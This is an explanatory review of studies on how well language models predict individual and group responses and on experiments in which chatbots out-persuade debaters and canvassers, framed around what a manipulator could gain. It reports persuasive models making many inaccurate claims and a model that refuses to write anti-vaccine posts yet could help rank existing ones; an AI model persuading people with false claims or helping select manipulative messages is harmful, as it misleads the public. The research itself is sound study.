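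Correlation and accuracy can improve by very different amounts. For one outcome, a feeling of lacking control, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. Peng and colleagues explain this with two people who rate themselves 2 and 4. Twins that answer 3 and 3 miss each person by one point, as do twins that answer 3 and 5, but the second pair puts the people in the right order. Someone with a few real answers could notice that the second pair's answers are one point too high, subtract that point and get both people right. Predictions can therefore contain useful information that the accuracy score doesn't reflect, although at the average correlation there is little to recover.

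Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, on the same personal data plus up to 650 participants' real answers to the question being predicted. The correlation between its predictions and people's real answers stayed below 0.29. The twins, which had received no answers to the new question, did as well as XGBoost did after training on about 180 people. This suggests that the language model used the personal data fairly well but didn't have enough information. Even when XGBoost had hundreds of participants' answers to learn from, 500 answers about a person explained less than 9% of the variance in a new answer. A larger training sample might have raised this figure, but no predictor could explain the part of the variance that comes from people's own inconsistency.

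Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 tuned on the panel's data, but the highest correlation, 0.232, came from the ordinary GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its output turned off. Twins based on Centaur did worse than those based on GPT-4.1. The researchers suggest that the Llama model Centaur is built on may be too weak, or that their surveys were too unlike the experiments in Centaur's training data.

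The twins' answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer was 25% of the scale away from its human's, but only 18% away from the model's answer with no personal data and 13% away from its answer with demographics alone. Even with a large file on each person, the model mostly gave stereotypical answers. It predicted personality better than politics, and did better for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views.

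The twins also made too few mistakes, tending to answer questions correctly when people did not. They showed a strong effect in a classic version of an experiment on defaults, where people tend to keep whatever option applies automatically, but did not show it in a new version. The classic result was most likely in the training data. This is a problem for judging tractability, because a model can appear to understand people in every experiment that is already famous.

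The weak correlation limits how many survey respondents researchers can replace with twins. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the limit depends on how well each twin matches its respondent, however close the average answers are. In the simplest case, where a researcher wants to estimate an average and twins cost nothing, the saving in respondents can't exceed r², which is about 4% at r = 0.197.

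### Interviews and Chiron

Joon Sung Park and colleagues had reported much better results in *Generative agent simulations of 1,000 people* (2024). An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their lives and opinions. A language model then received the transcript and answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, as that person. It matched the person's answers 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time, so the model was 85% as accurate as the participants themselves. With only demographic data, it was 71% as accurate.

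The twin panel was partly an attempt to repeat this success with public data. On questions held back from the original survey, the twins in *Twin-2K-500* were 72% accurate, or 88% of the ceiling, but they reproduced only about half of the experimental effects tested. Peng and colleagues then ran the new studies.

Ye, Huo and colleagues trained a model directly on data from people, instead of describing each person to a general-purpose model. Their preprint, *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (November 2026), presents the result, Chiron. They started with Qwen3.6, an open Chinese model with 35 billion parameters, and trained a small set of added weights, as Centaur's builders did. In most of the examples for individual-level prediction, Chiron is given part of what a person has answered or written and has to predict the rest. The training data include more than a million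 such decisions.

A second kind of training has Chiron estimate 109 psychological traits from the same internal summary of the person that it uses for prediction. This is meant to make the summary reflect stable traits, which should carry over to new questions. A third kind trains it to reproduce the spread of answers and the treatment effects in published experiments, which matters more for predicting groups than individuals.

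Ye and colleagues tested Chiron on 4,767 cases from 29 areas, mostly personality and attitude questionnaires, and counted only exact answers as correct. Chiron averaged 50.4%, while the general-purpose models GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged between 39.3% and 41.8%. The preprint reports a relative improvement of up to 28.4%, which is Chiron's lead over the weakest of these three. Its relative lead over the strongest, GPT-6 Sol, is 21%. Ye and colleagues also ran all the models with reasoning switched off, which may have lowered the general-purpose models' scores and so somewhat inflated Chiron's lead.

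Some of Chiron's largest leads come from tests that measure something other than a person's choices. On the blog test, Chiron scored 89% and the best competitor 68%. But a language model wrote both the questions and the answer key from the bloggers' posts, so a correct answer is one that matches that model's summary of the blogger. On labels for self-esteem in social-media posts, Chiron scored 88% and GPT-6 Sol 48%. Chiron may have partly learned how that dataset assigns its labels, which the other models had no chance to do. On the World Values Survey, where people state their own attitudes, Chiron led GPT-6 Sol by only 71% to 70%.

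The results for unfamiliar questionnaires matter most for tractability. Chiron led the best competitor by 9.7 percentage points in the 25 areas included in its prediction training, and by 2.1 points (39.1% to 37.0%) in four areas that Ye and colleagues had left out of that training. Three of those four questionnaires were not new to Chiron, because its training in estimating traits had included about 2,000 people's answers to each. On the fourth, a personality inventory, Chiron scored 34.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 34.0%, a difference well within the margin of error.

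Ye and colleagues criticise earlier models such as Centaur for learning shortcuts that generalise poorly, but their own results don't rule out the same problem. For the 29-area comparison, they also don't report the score from always choosing the most common answer, or a ceiling based on how consistently people repeat their answers when retested. Without these, it is hard to tell how much of the 50.4% depends on knowing anything about the individual.

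Chiron's trait estimates do allow a comparison between people. Its estimates, made from people's writing alone, correlated with the writers' own questionnaire scores at 0.39 on average, compared with 0.32 to 0.35 for the general-purpose models. The results varied with the subject of the writing. Chiron's correlation was 0.64 for anxiety in texts about the writers' worries during the pandemic, where GPT-6 Sol did equally well, but only 0.27 for openness to experience in ordinary Reddit posts.

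### Why the scores disagree

Park's 85%, Peng's 75% and Chiron's 50% measure different things, so they can't be ranked against each other. On a question with five ordered options, a model that always misses by one option is 75% accurate by Peng's measure and 0% by Chiron's.

Dividing by the ceiling makes comparison harder still, because a percentage of the ceiling means little without the baseline's percentage. Peng's twins reach 92% of the retest score, which looks better than Park's 85%. By the same calculation, a model with no personal data reaches 90% and random answers reach 77%.

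Correlations are no more reliable. Peng and colleagues point out that Park's team calculated them across questions for each person, while their own study calculated them across people for each question. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) also distinguishes the two methods. Suppose Maria rates the canteen's bread 7, its soup 5 and its liver 2, and Tom gives every dish one point less. If a model predicts 6, 4 and 2 for everybody, its predictions correlate at 0.99 with both Maria's and Tom's ratings, because both like bread best and liver least. But its predictions don't show that Maria likes soup more than Tom does. A high correlation across questions may reflect only what nearly everybody has in common.

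These points resolve only part of the conflict. Interviews raised the score in Park's test from 71% to 85% of the ceiling, while the full record in Peng's test hardly improved accuracy over demographics. The most likely explanation is that the answers Park's model had to predict were much closer to the information it was given. A two-hour conversation about someone's life and opinions will often contain the answer to a question on the General Social Survey, or something near it. Similarly, Chiron usually receives some of a person's answers to a questionnaire and predicts others from the same one, and psychologists deliberately write several questions about the same trait. Peng and colleagues instead asked about reactions to new material. They also note that the earlier tests used known surveys and experiments, which may have been in the models' training data.

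The differences within each study fit this explanation. Chiron lost most of its lead on questionnaires outside its prediction training. The twins did relatively well on personality, the subject of most of the questions in their files. Landgrebe and Smith's remarks about context would lead us to expect both results. But the studies differ in other ways too, and a long interview may reveal more about a person than 500 questionnaire answers do. To settle this, researchers would have to interview the members of a panel like Toubia's and test both kinds of twin on the same new questions.

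A manipulator may be able to shorten this distance by asking his target about matters close to the decision he wants to influence. In these tests, the predicting model worked from a record that other people had chosen. It could not ask the person questions, and it did not have to persuade the person to answer differently.

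## Tests of predicting groups, experiments and events

A manipulator who sends one message to a million people only needs to know which message works best on average, and averages are much easier to predict than individual responses. Language models can now forecast the results of many survey experiments about as well as a panel of social scientists. They do worse at predicting the size of effects, behaviour outside surveys and outcomes that depend on how people react to one another.

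### Which errors cancel

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 voters about a candidate whom half the electorate supports. Because chance decides whom he reaches, his result will typically miss by 1.6 percentage points. Now suppose the candidate's supporters are less willing to answer polls, which lowers the result by another 3 points. If each respondent's answer has a random error with standard deviation s, all n answers share an error b, and the two are unrelated, then:

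typical error of the average = √(b² + s²/n)

The poll's total error is √(3² + 1.6²), or 3.4 points. Asking 100,000 voters would cut the random error to 0.16 points, but the poll would still be off by about 3 points.

The formula also applies to simulated respondents. A researcher can collect 100,000 answers from a language model in an afternoon, but they all share that model's errors. Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, adds that simulated answers cluster too tightly, so their average looks more precise than it is. Madden argues that a language model interpolates from patterns in its training text rather than sampling a population, but accepts that this may be good enough for widely discussed topics.

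### Predicting what an experiment will find

The largest test of whether language models can predict treatment effects is *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues), published in Nature in July 2026. It covered 70 survey experiments with nationally representative American samples, which included 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The researchers gave GPT-4 the profile of a fictitious participant, including age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and ideology, followed by the material that one group of real participants had seen. GPT-4 then answered the survey question as that person. The researchers used the difference between two groups' average simulated answers as the predicted treatment effect.

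The predictions correlated strongly with the measured effects. In an earlier version of the study, which Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues describe in *AI Forecasting*, the correlation was 0.85 and GPT-4 matched or outperformed human forecasters. The published abstract is more cautious, describing GPT-4's accuracy as similar to that of pooled human forecasts.

GPT-4's training data might have included the results, so the researchers separately checked studies that had not been published or posted when that data ended. The correlation remained high, which means GPT-4 wasn't just reproducing results from its training data. That data probably did include many similar experiments, though, so the check is stronger evidence that GPT-4 can predict results in familiar kinds of studies than in new situations.

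The model was much worse at judging the size of the effects. It overestimated them by a factor of about two, according to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* in the German newspaper taz, which adds that human forecasters do the same. Overestimating every effect by the same factor doesn't lower the correlation. If three messages raise support by 1, 2 and 4 points, predictions of 2, 4 and 8 correlate perfectly with the results.

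Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, compared GPT-4's predictions with a forecast that no message has any effect. On the 156 effects that the original experimenters had hypothesised, GPT-4's predictions correlated with the actual effects at r = 0.81, but their mean squared error was only 10% lower than the zero forecast's. The researchers then rescaled the predictions for each study by a factor estimated from the other studies, which brought the error to 66% below the zero forecast's. That is about as much as a correlation of 0.81 allows, since 0.81² is 0.66. A persuader with records of a few dozen past campaigns could make the same correction.

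The zero forecast is hard to beat because most survey messages hardly change anyone's answers. Shao and colleagues also tested whether each prediction was statistically equivalent to the measured effect, within 0.2 standard deviations. GPT-4's unscaled predictions passed for 58 of the 156 effects, and the zero forecast passed for 72, including 42 of those 58. The other 16 are better evidence that GPT-4's predictions contained some information about the messages. A model with equally noisy predictions that ignored the messages would have passed for fewer than two effects where the zero forecast failed.

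A persuader often only has to rank messages. Suppose the effects of ten messages follow a bell curve, raising support by 2 points on average with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of the ten would raise support by about 3.5 points, compared with an average of 2 for one chosen at random. Choosing the message with the highest predicted effect would raise support by about 3.2 points if predictions correlate with effects at 0.8, and 2.6 points if they correlate at 0.4. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested a harmful use of such ranking, checking whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. In a commentary on the study, the economist Steve Bickley points out that a model may refuse to write such posts but still help someone choose among existing ones.

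The correlation of 0.8 probably overstates how well a model can choose among rival messages, because it comes from comparing effects across many different experiments. Megastudies, which test many interventions on the same outcome, are closer to that task. On 15 megastudies with 606 effects, GPT-4's correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that the earlier version of the study found low correlations for field experiments, which measure what people do in everyday settings. Correlations were also low for differences in effect between demographic groups, so a model may be able to predict which message works best overall but not which groups it works best on.

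Tests on other collections of experiments gave similar results. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024), three language models reproduced 73–81% of the main effects from 156 psychology experiments, but only 46–63% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. The simulated effects were again two to three times too large, and the models did worse on socially sensitive topics. For field experiments, *Simulating Public Opinion* cites a test in which GPT-4 chose the right conclusion about 78% of the time across 319 published studies. It was less accurate for studies of gender and studies outside Western countries. Choosing the right conclusion is easier than estimating the size of an effect, and GPT-4 may have read some of the published results.

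### Training on past experiments

GPT-4 had no special training for this task. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained open models, which they called SOCRATES, on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, 2025). Each training example pairs a participant's answer with their demographic profile, the material they were shown and the question they were asked.

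Kolluri and colleagues scored their models mainly by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the predicted answers would have to move along the scale to match the real ones. If everyone answers 4 on a scale from 0 to 10 and the model predicts 5 for everyone, the distance is one point, or 0.1 after dividing by the length of the scale. On experiments that were not in its training data, the best SOCRATES model's distance was 26% smaller than that of the model it was built from and 13% smaller than GPT-4o's. When its training data included other conditions of the same experiment, the improvement was 71%.

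The 71% is weak evidence that a model can predict the effect of a new message. Most treatments have small effects, so people in a new condition will answer much as people in the other conditions did. A model could score well by copying the earlier distribution, without any information about the new message. The improvement on unseen experiments is more informative for a persuader, but it also measures how well the model matches answers and gives little direct evidence about treatment effects.

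Ye and colleagues, who built Chiron, tested it on 25 treatment effects from eight studies that were not in its training data. They measured effects by Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Chiron's average error was 0.224, while the average errors of general-purpose models ranged from 1.254 to 3.895. Ye and colleagues claim that Chiron therefore reduces the error by 82–94%. It also predicted the direction correctly for 38 of 42 effects.

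Most of this reduction probably comes from making the simulated people's answers more varied. Suppose two groups of people average 4.0 and 4.5 on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The effect is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. A model that predicts both averages perfectly but gives its simulated people a standard deviation of 0.2 will produce an effect of 2.5. General-purpose models tend to make the spread too small, while Chiron's builders trained it to reproduce the published spread. Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.8 large, so a forecast of zero for every effect would probably have beaten the general-purpose models too. An average miss of 0.224 is still slightly larger than a conventionally small effect.

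### Realistic answers with the wrong effect

Researchers who simulate an experiment that nobody has run can't check the predicted effect against a real result, so they often check whether the simulated answers resemble real ones. Li and Ji call this resemblance statistical realism and argue that it is poor evidence that a model can estimate effects. A model can produce realistic answers and still estimate an effect incorrectly.

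| Source | Average without message | Average with message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 62 | 2 |
| Model A | 61 | 66 | 5 |
| Model B | 45 | 47 | 2 |

Model A is much closer to people's answers but gets the effect badly wrong. Model B misses both averages by 15 points but predicts the effect exactly, because the same error is in both averages and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A large error shared by both conditions may therefore leave the predicted effect accurate, while a small error in only one condition can double the predicted effect.

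Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether this happens in practice. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries had received one of 11 climate-related interventions or none. Three language models simulated each participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policy and environmental action. The models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, close to the 23 to 24 points for two simple regressions. But their estimates of the interventions' average effects were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions. The regressions had learned from real participants' answers, so the comparison doesn't show that they would be more accurate without such data. Still, two methods can predict individual answers about equally well even when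 one has about twice the error in estimating effects.

Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers often made predictions of an intervention's effect less accurate. Li and Ji selected prompts using only people who had received no intervention, as a researcher without experimental results would have to do. Showing each model examples from similar respondents gave the most realistic answers for all three models, but it increased the error in predicted effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For environmental action, Claude 3 Haiku's error rose from 8 points to 44. This is likely because other people's answers help a model place someone on the scale but do little to help it predict what a message will change.

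The models also overstated the link between attitudes and action. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking environmental action was 0.11 among people and 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers. A prompt based on a psychological theory linking values to behaviour raised the model's correlation to 0.75. When the researchers rewrote interventions to argue the opposite, predicted effects on attitudes generally fell, but those on action showed no consistent pattern. The simulation would therefore be least reliable for a persuader who needs people to act.

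The objection doesn't overturn the Nature study, because Ashokkumar and colleagues compared predicted effects with measured ones. It applies more strongly to SOCRATES's main score and to digital twins, whose builders often cite matching survey answers as evidence of accuracy. Li and Ji used three small, inexpensive models, and the two further experiments that gave similar results were also about climate change. Better models might make smaller errors, but we couldn't tell from their realism alone.

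Newer models can still mispredict the effect of a simple message. Shao and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to simulate experiments that told people how widely others in their country supported action on climate change. Participants' beliefs about what others thought moved by 0.351 standard deviations in the real experiments and by 0.065 in the simulations. Because the model underestimated the effect, halving its predictions, as one might after reading about GPT-4, would have made them worse.

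### Human experts as forecasters

How good these scores are depends partly on how well people do at the same task. In *Predicting Experimental Results: Who Knows What?* (2018), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academic experts to forecast the results of an experiment. Nearly 10,000 online workers had alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes, under different kinds of payment and encouragement. The experts saw the results of three versions and forecast 15 others. Their average forecast correlated with the results at 0.77 and beat 96% of the individual experts. Much of the disagreement among experts was noise, which averaging removed. Many experts also shared mistaken beliefs, such as that very low pay would reduce effort, and averaging could not correct these.

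Academic rank and citations did not predict who forecast well. Non-experts, including students and online workers, were about as good as the experts at ranking the versions, though worse at estimating the results. Knowledge of what motivates people seems widespread enough for a language model to pick up from ordinary text.

*Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared how well language models and experts predicted the results of one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. The pooled forecasts of 119 experts correlated with the measured effects at 0.87. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89, and those of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, at 0.07. We can't tell from a single study how models and experts compare in general, but the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is a reason not to treat one model's failure as a limit on what can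 be predicted.

Bickley notes that in the Nature study, forecasts that combined GPT-4 with people were more accurate than either alone. The two must have made partly different mistakes, so neither had reached the highest possible accuracy. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) takes a related approach, using model predictions to make estimates from real participants more precise, while the participants' answers can correct the model.

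Experts do much worse when they forecast how society will change. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Igor Grossmann and colleagues, 2023) describes two tournaments in which teams of social scientists received past data and made monthly forecasts for up to a year, on subjects such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias. On average, the teams did no better than simple statistical rules, such as extending a straight line or assuming that the latest value would persist. They also did no better than the pooled forecasts of 802 members of the public. Teams were more accurate if they had expertise in the subject or used simpler models.

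The difference between the two tasks helps explain the results. In a randomised experiment, an election or a pandemic affects both groups, so its effect largely cancels when the researcher compares them. Someone forecasting polarisation next May has to predict those events as well. Forecasters in the first of Grossmann's tournaments faced this difficulty, because it began in May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

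### When people copy one another

Averages also become unpredictable when people influence one another. The sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts demonstrated this in the Music Lab experiment, published as *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). More than 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The experimenters assigned the others at random to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

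All eight worlds began with the same songs and no downloads, and visitors were assigned to them at random, but different songs became popular in different worlds. "Lockdown" by the band 52metro ranked 26th among visitors who chose without seeing the download counts, but it came first in one world and 40th in another. Popularity was also more unequal when visitors could see the counts. Both inequality and unpredictability increased in a second version, which made the counts harder to ignore by sorting the songs by popularity. Quality still mattered, in that the songs most popular among visitors who couldn't see the counts rarely did badly and the least popular rarely did well.

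This can happen even if everyone follows a known rule. Suppose two equally good songs each start with one download, and each new listener picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. If the first listener picks song A, A has two downloads out of three, and the next listener picks it with probability 2/3. The shares eventually settle, but A's final share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, so even someone who knows the rule can't forecast the winner at the start.

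The forecast improves quickly once people begin to choose. If 70 of the first 100 listeners pick song A, its final share will very probably fall between 61% and 78%. A manipulator who added ten false downloads for A at the start would raise its expected final share from 50% to 92%. Real listeners follow popularity less closely than this rule assumes. When Salganik and Watts later inverted the popularity counts, many songs followed their false rankings, but the best ones recovered over time. Someone who acts early may therefore be able to influence an outcome fairly easily, even if nobody can predict it.

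Simulated societies should, in principle, let a planner run such a process many times and see the range of outcomes. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tests whether groups of language models behave enough like groups of people for this to work. Its benchmark, SILICA, has 12 open models play games for which human results are available. In one game, each of four players receives 20 points a round and decides how many to put into a common pool. Every point contributed returns 0.4 points to each player, so the contributor loses 0.6 points while the group as a whole gains 0.6. People start by contributing about half their points and give less as the rounds go on.

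In the first round, eight of the 11 models with results for this game contributed about as much as people do, but none of them matched people's contributions at the end. A simulation can therefore start out realistic and become less so as the agents react to one another. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate, no model's rate of cooperation fell within the human range. Listing the two possible actions in the opposite order reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

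Bin Tareaf also checked whether the models respond to incentives or repeat famous results. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Normally a rejection leaves both with nothing, but he changed the rules so that the player who rejects receives 40 points. A player trying to earn the most should then reject every offer below 40. Only one of the 12 models, the one trained to reason, set its threshold at 40. A second check examined how groups of agents agree on a common name for something from a list. They needed little negotiation because they favoured the same names from the start. Giving each agent the list in a different order disrupted this shared preference, so the agents had to negotiate, and agreement took one and a half to two and a half times as long in seven of eight models.

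The models in SILICA were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and the best current models may do better. Their makers would still need to show this by testing them on final outcomes in unfamiliar games, because realistic opening moves are weak evidence that a model will predict those outcomes correctly.

Companies already sell forecasts from simulated populations. *AI开始预测人类* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, reports that the start-up Aaru took a day to reproduce a complex survey by the consultancy EY, with closely matching results. It also reports that Aaru's forecast of the 2024 US presidential election was wrong. The article reasonably concludes that reproducing past results is different from predicting future ones.

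One missed election is weak evidence against the method. Donald Trump won the national vote by about 1.5 percentage points, so an error of two or three points was enough to predict the wrong winner. Many averages of ordinary polls also put Kamala Harris slightly ahead. Adding more simulated voters wouldn't have corrected the error if they all shared it. A fair test would compare predicted and actual vote shares over many elections, including lopsided ones, and compare the method's errors with those of a baseline such as the latest polls.

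### AI in forecasting tournaments

In forecasting tournaments, competitors give probabilities for events such as elections, wars and price changes, and the organisers score the forecasts when the outcomes are known. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

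On the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench in October 2025, superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments, scored 0.081 after adjusting for question difficulty (lower is better). The best language model scored 0.101. Models had been improving by about 0.016 a year, and if that trend continued, they would match superforecasters around the end of 2026. However, Astral Codex Ten's assessment from May 2026 put AI far behind professional forecasters.

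AI systems have had their most striking results in the seasonal Metaculus Cup. A system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants in the summer 2025 Cup, and an AI system has reportedly since won one of the seasonal Cups. Luck plays a large part in who finishes first, because a Cup has only a few dozen questions and one surprising event can decide several of them. Even if 500 forecasters were equally skilled, one of them would still win. High places in several seasons are harder to attribute to luck.

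Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events. A Cup victory doesn't refute this, because most of the entrants are volunteers and some of the questions aren't about geopolitics, but the prediction looks less secure now than it did then. Their argument depends on humans being close to the limit set by irreducible error. The trend on ForecastBench may soon test that directly, because a clear and lasting AI lead over superforecasters would mean that the humans had room to improve.

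Forecasting the results of experiments is closer to what a persuader needs, and GPT-4 had already matched pooled experts at it. Lippert and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between its predictions and the actual effects. The predictions therefore explained 79% of the differences between effects, so even a perfect forecaster could not have done much better in that study. In such cases, a machine's main advantage over experts would be cost, because few persuaders can ask 119 social scientists to compare 10,000 draft messages, but many could pay for a language model to do it.

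## Experiments in changing beliefs and choices

Picking the best of 10,000 draft messages is useful only if the best one changes what people think or do. In recent experiments, language models changed people's minds in short text conversations, and did so better than trained debaters and fundraisers. They seem to succeed mainly by giving more arguments, and information about the listener hardly helps them. In simple laboratory games, though, researchers have steered people's choices by first modeling how they choose.

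### Measuring persuasion

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot can raise support for a tax on sugar. She asks 2,000 people how much they agree with the tax on a scale from 0 to 100, and their answers average 50. She then randomly assigns each person to one of two conversations. In one, the chatbot argues for the tax, and in the other, the control, it discusses gardening. Everyone then answers the question again. If the first group now averages 61 and the control group 52, the treatment effect is the difference, 9 points. The control group's 2-point rise may come from that morning's news or from having to think about the tax, either of which should have affected both groups alike.

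An average effect of 9 points could mean that everyone moved by 9 points, or that 30% of people moved by 30 points and the rest stayed where they were, so we can't infer from it how many people changed their minds. To find out whether the change lasts, researchers have to ask the same people again weeks or months later.

A chatbot can persuade people without an accurate model of any of them. A leaflet persuades some readers although it contains no model of them, because its writer knew which arguments usually work. A language model has picked up similar knowledge from its training text and can use the same arguments with everyone. We can therefore infer little about how predictable individuals are from the size of a treatment effect. A better test is to give the chatbot facts about a random half of the participants and see whether it persuades them more than the other half.

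### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant chatted with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants could stop after two exchanges, but the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The average persuasive effect across conditions was 9.4 percentage points.

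The researchers varied the model's size, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the participant.

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| A second model to choose each reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| A second model to choose each reply (commercial models) | 0.6 |
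| Instructions to use facts, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the difference between them probably comes from post-training, the further training developers give a model after it has learned to predict text. That difference was slightly larger than the 3.2-point gain predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power. A routine update could therefore make a model much more persuasive.

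The second model, called a reward model, was trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a participant's opinion would move. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. So prediction helps a persuader even when it is used only to rank drafts. Commercial models gained less, possibly because their drafts were too alike for the choice to matter much. Training models to imitate the most persuasive conversations made no clear difference.

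Among eight sets of instructions, the most effective told the model to supply facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Two approaches that rely on understanding the listener, drawing out the person's views before arguing and fitting the argument to their moral values, did worse than that basic instruction. Across the eight, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

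The gains in persuasion came with lower accuracy. An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, judged 81% of the models' claims accurate overall. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the instructions asked for facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The 500 conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive moved opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The models made about 22 checkable claims in each of these conversations, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate.

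The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. The errors look more like a by-product of producing many claims.

### Knowing the listener

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal information. The simplest included the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it in the model's instructions. The other two added nine facts, such as age, education, party and trust in AI, and used them to train either the chatbot or the reward model. Personal information added 0.43 points on average, about a twentieth of the average effect, and no method added more than one point in any experiment.

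Of these results, this one bears most directly on whether individuals are predictable, but it has two very different explanations. Suppose a chatbot can use either of two arguments. The first would move half the audience 12 points and the second would move them 8, while the other half would respond the opposite way. Using the same argument on everyone would move people 10 points on average. A chatbot that always picked the right argument for each person would average 12 points, but one that picked correctly 60% of the time would average 10.4.

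Suppose instead that people are more alike, so that the better argument moves each person 10.4 points and the worse one 9.6. A chatbot that knew everyone perfectly would also move them 10.4 points. A gain of 0.4 points could therefore mean either that people differ a lot and the model predicts the differences badly, or that they differ so little that even a perfect predictor would gain little.

The weak individual-level predictions of digital twins favour the first explanation. But the chatbots also had each person's own reasons for the opinion at stake, and this highly relevant information still made little difference, which favours the second. If people mostly respond alike, persuaders have little need for personal data, and restricting access to it would protect the public less than many people hope.

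The gain of 0.43 points also covers only the information the chatbot had about the participant before the conversation started. A chatbot without that information can still adjust to the participant's replies. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively, than a 200-word message by the same model. Some of that difference may come from adjusting to the participant, though a nine-minute conversation also leaves room for more arguments. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports that neither customised messages nor deeper conversations worked better than a single basic argument. The two studies nearly agree about customising but disagree about conversation. Hackenburg's positive result for conversation is hard to dismiss because of the size of the sample.

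Personal data also has uses that these experiments didn't test. Participants discussed randomly assigned issues, whereas a fraudster can use personal data to choose a target, pose as a colleague or find something to threaten the target with.

### Against debaters and canvassers

If AI persuades mainly by supplying information, it might persuade better than people who are much better than average at understanding an audience. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 participants between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants each chatted by text about one of ten UK policies, without knowing whether they were talking to a human or an AI system, while a control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

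The researchers tried to give the humans a good chance. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which policies to use and spent about eight paid hours preparing, and the best could win £1,000. Another group came from the top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
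|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Of the participants who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. The researchers also estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 human persuaders (online workers, tournament performers and debaters), and none exceeded the AI average.

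Forty-three of the debaters returned and spent eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them chat with the AI system that had beaten them, and showed them how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener and what the AI system would have written instead. They improved by about one point, which could be chance, and AI still led by 4.1 points.

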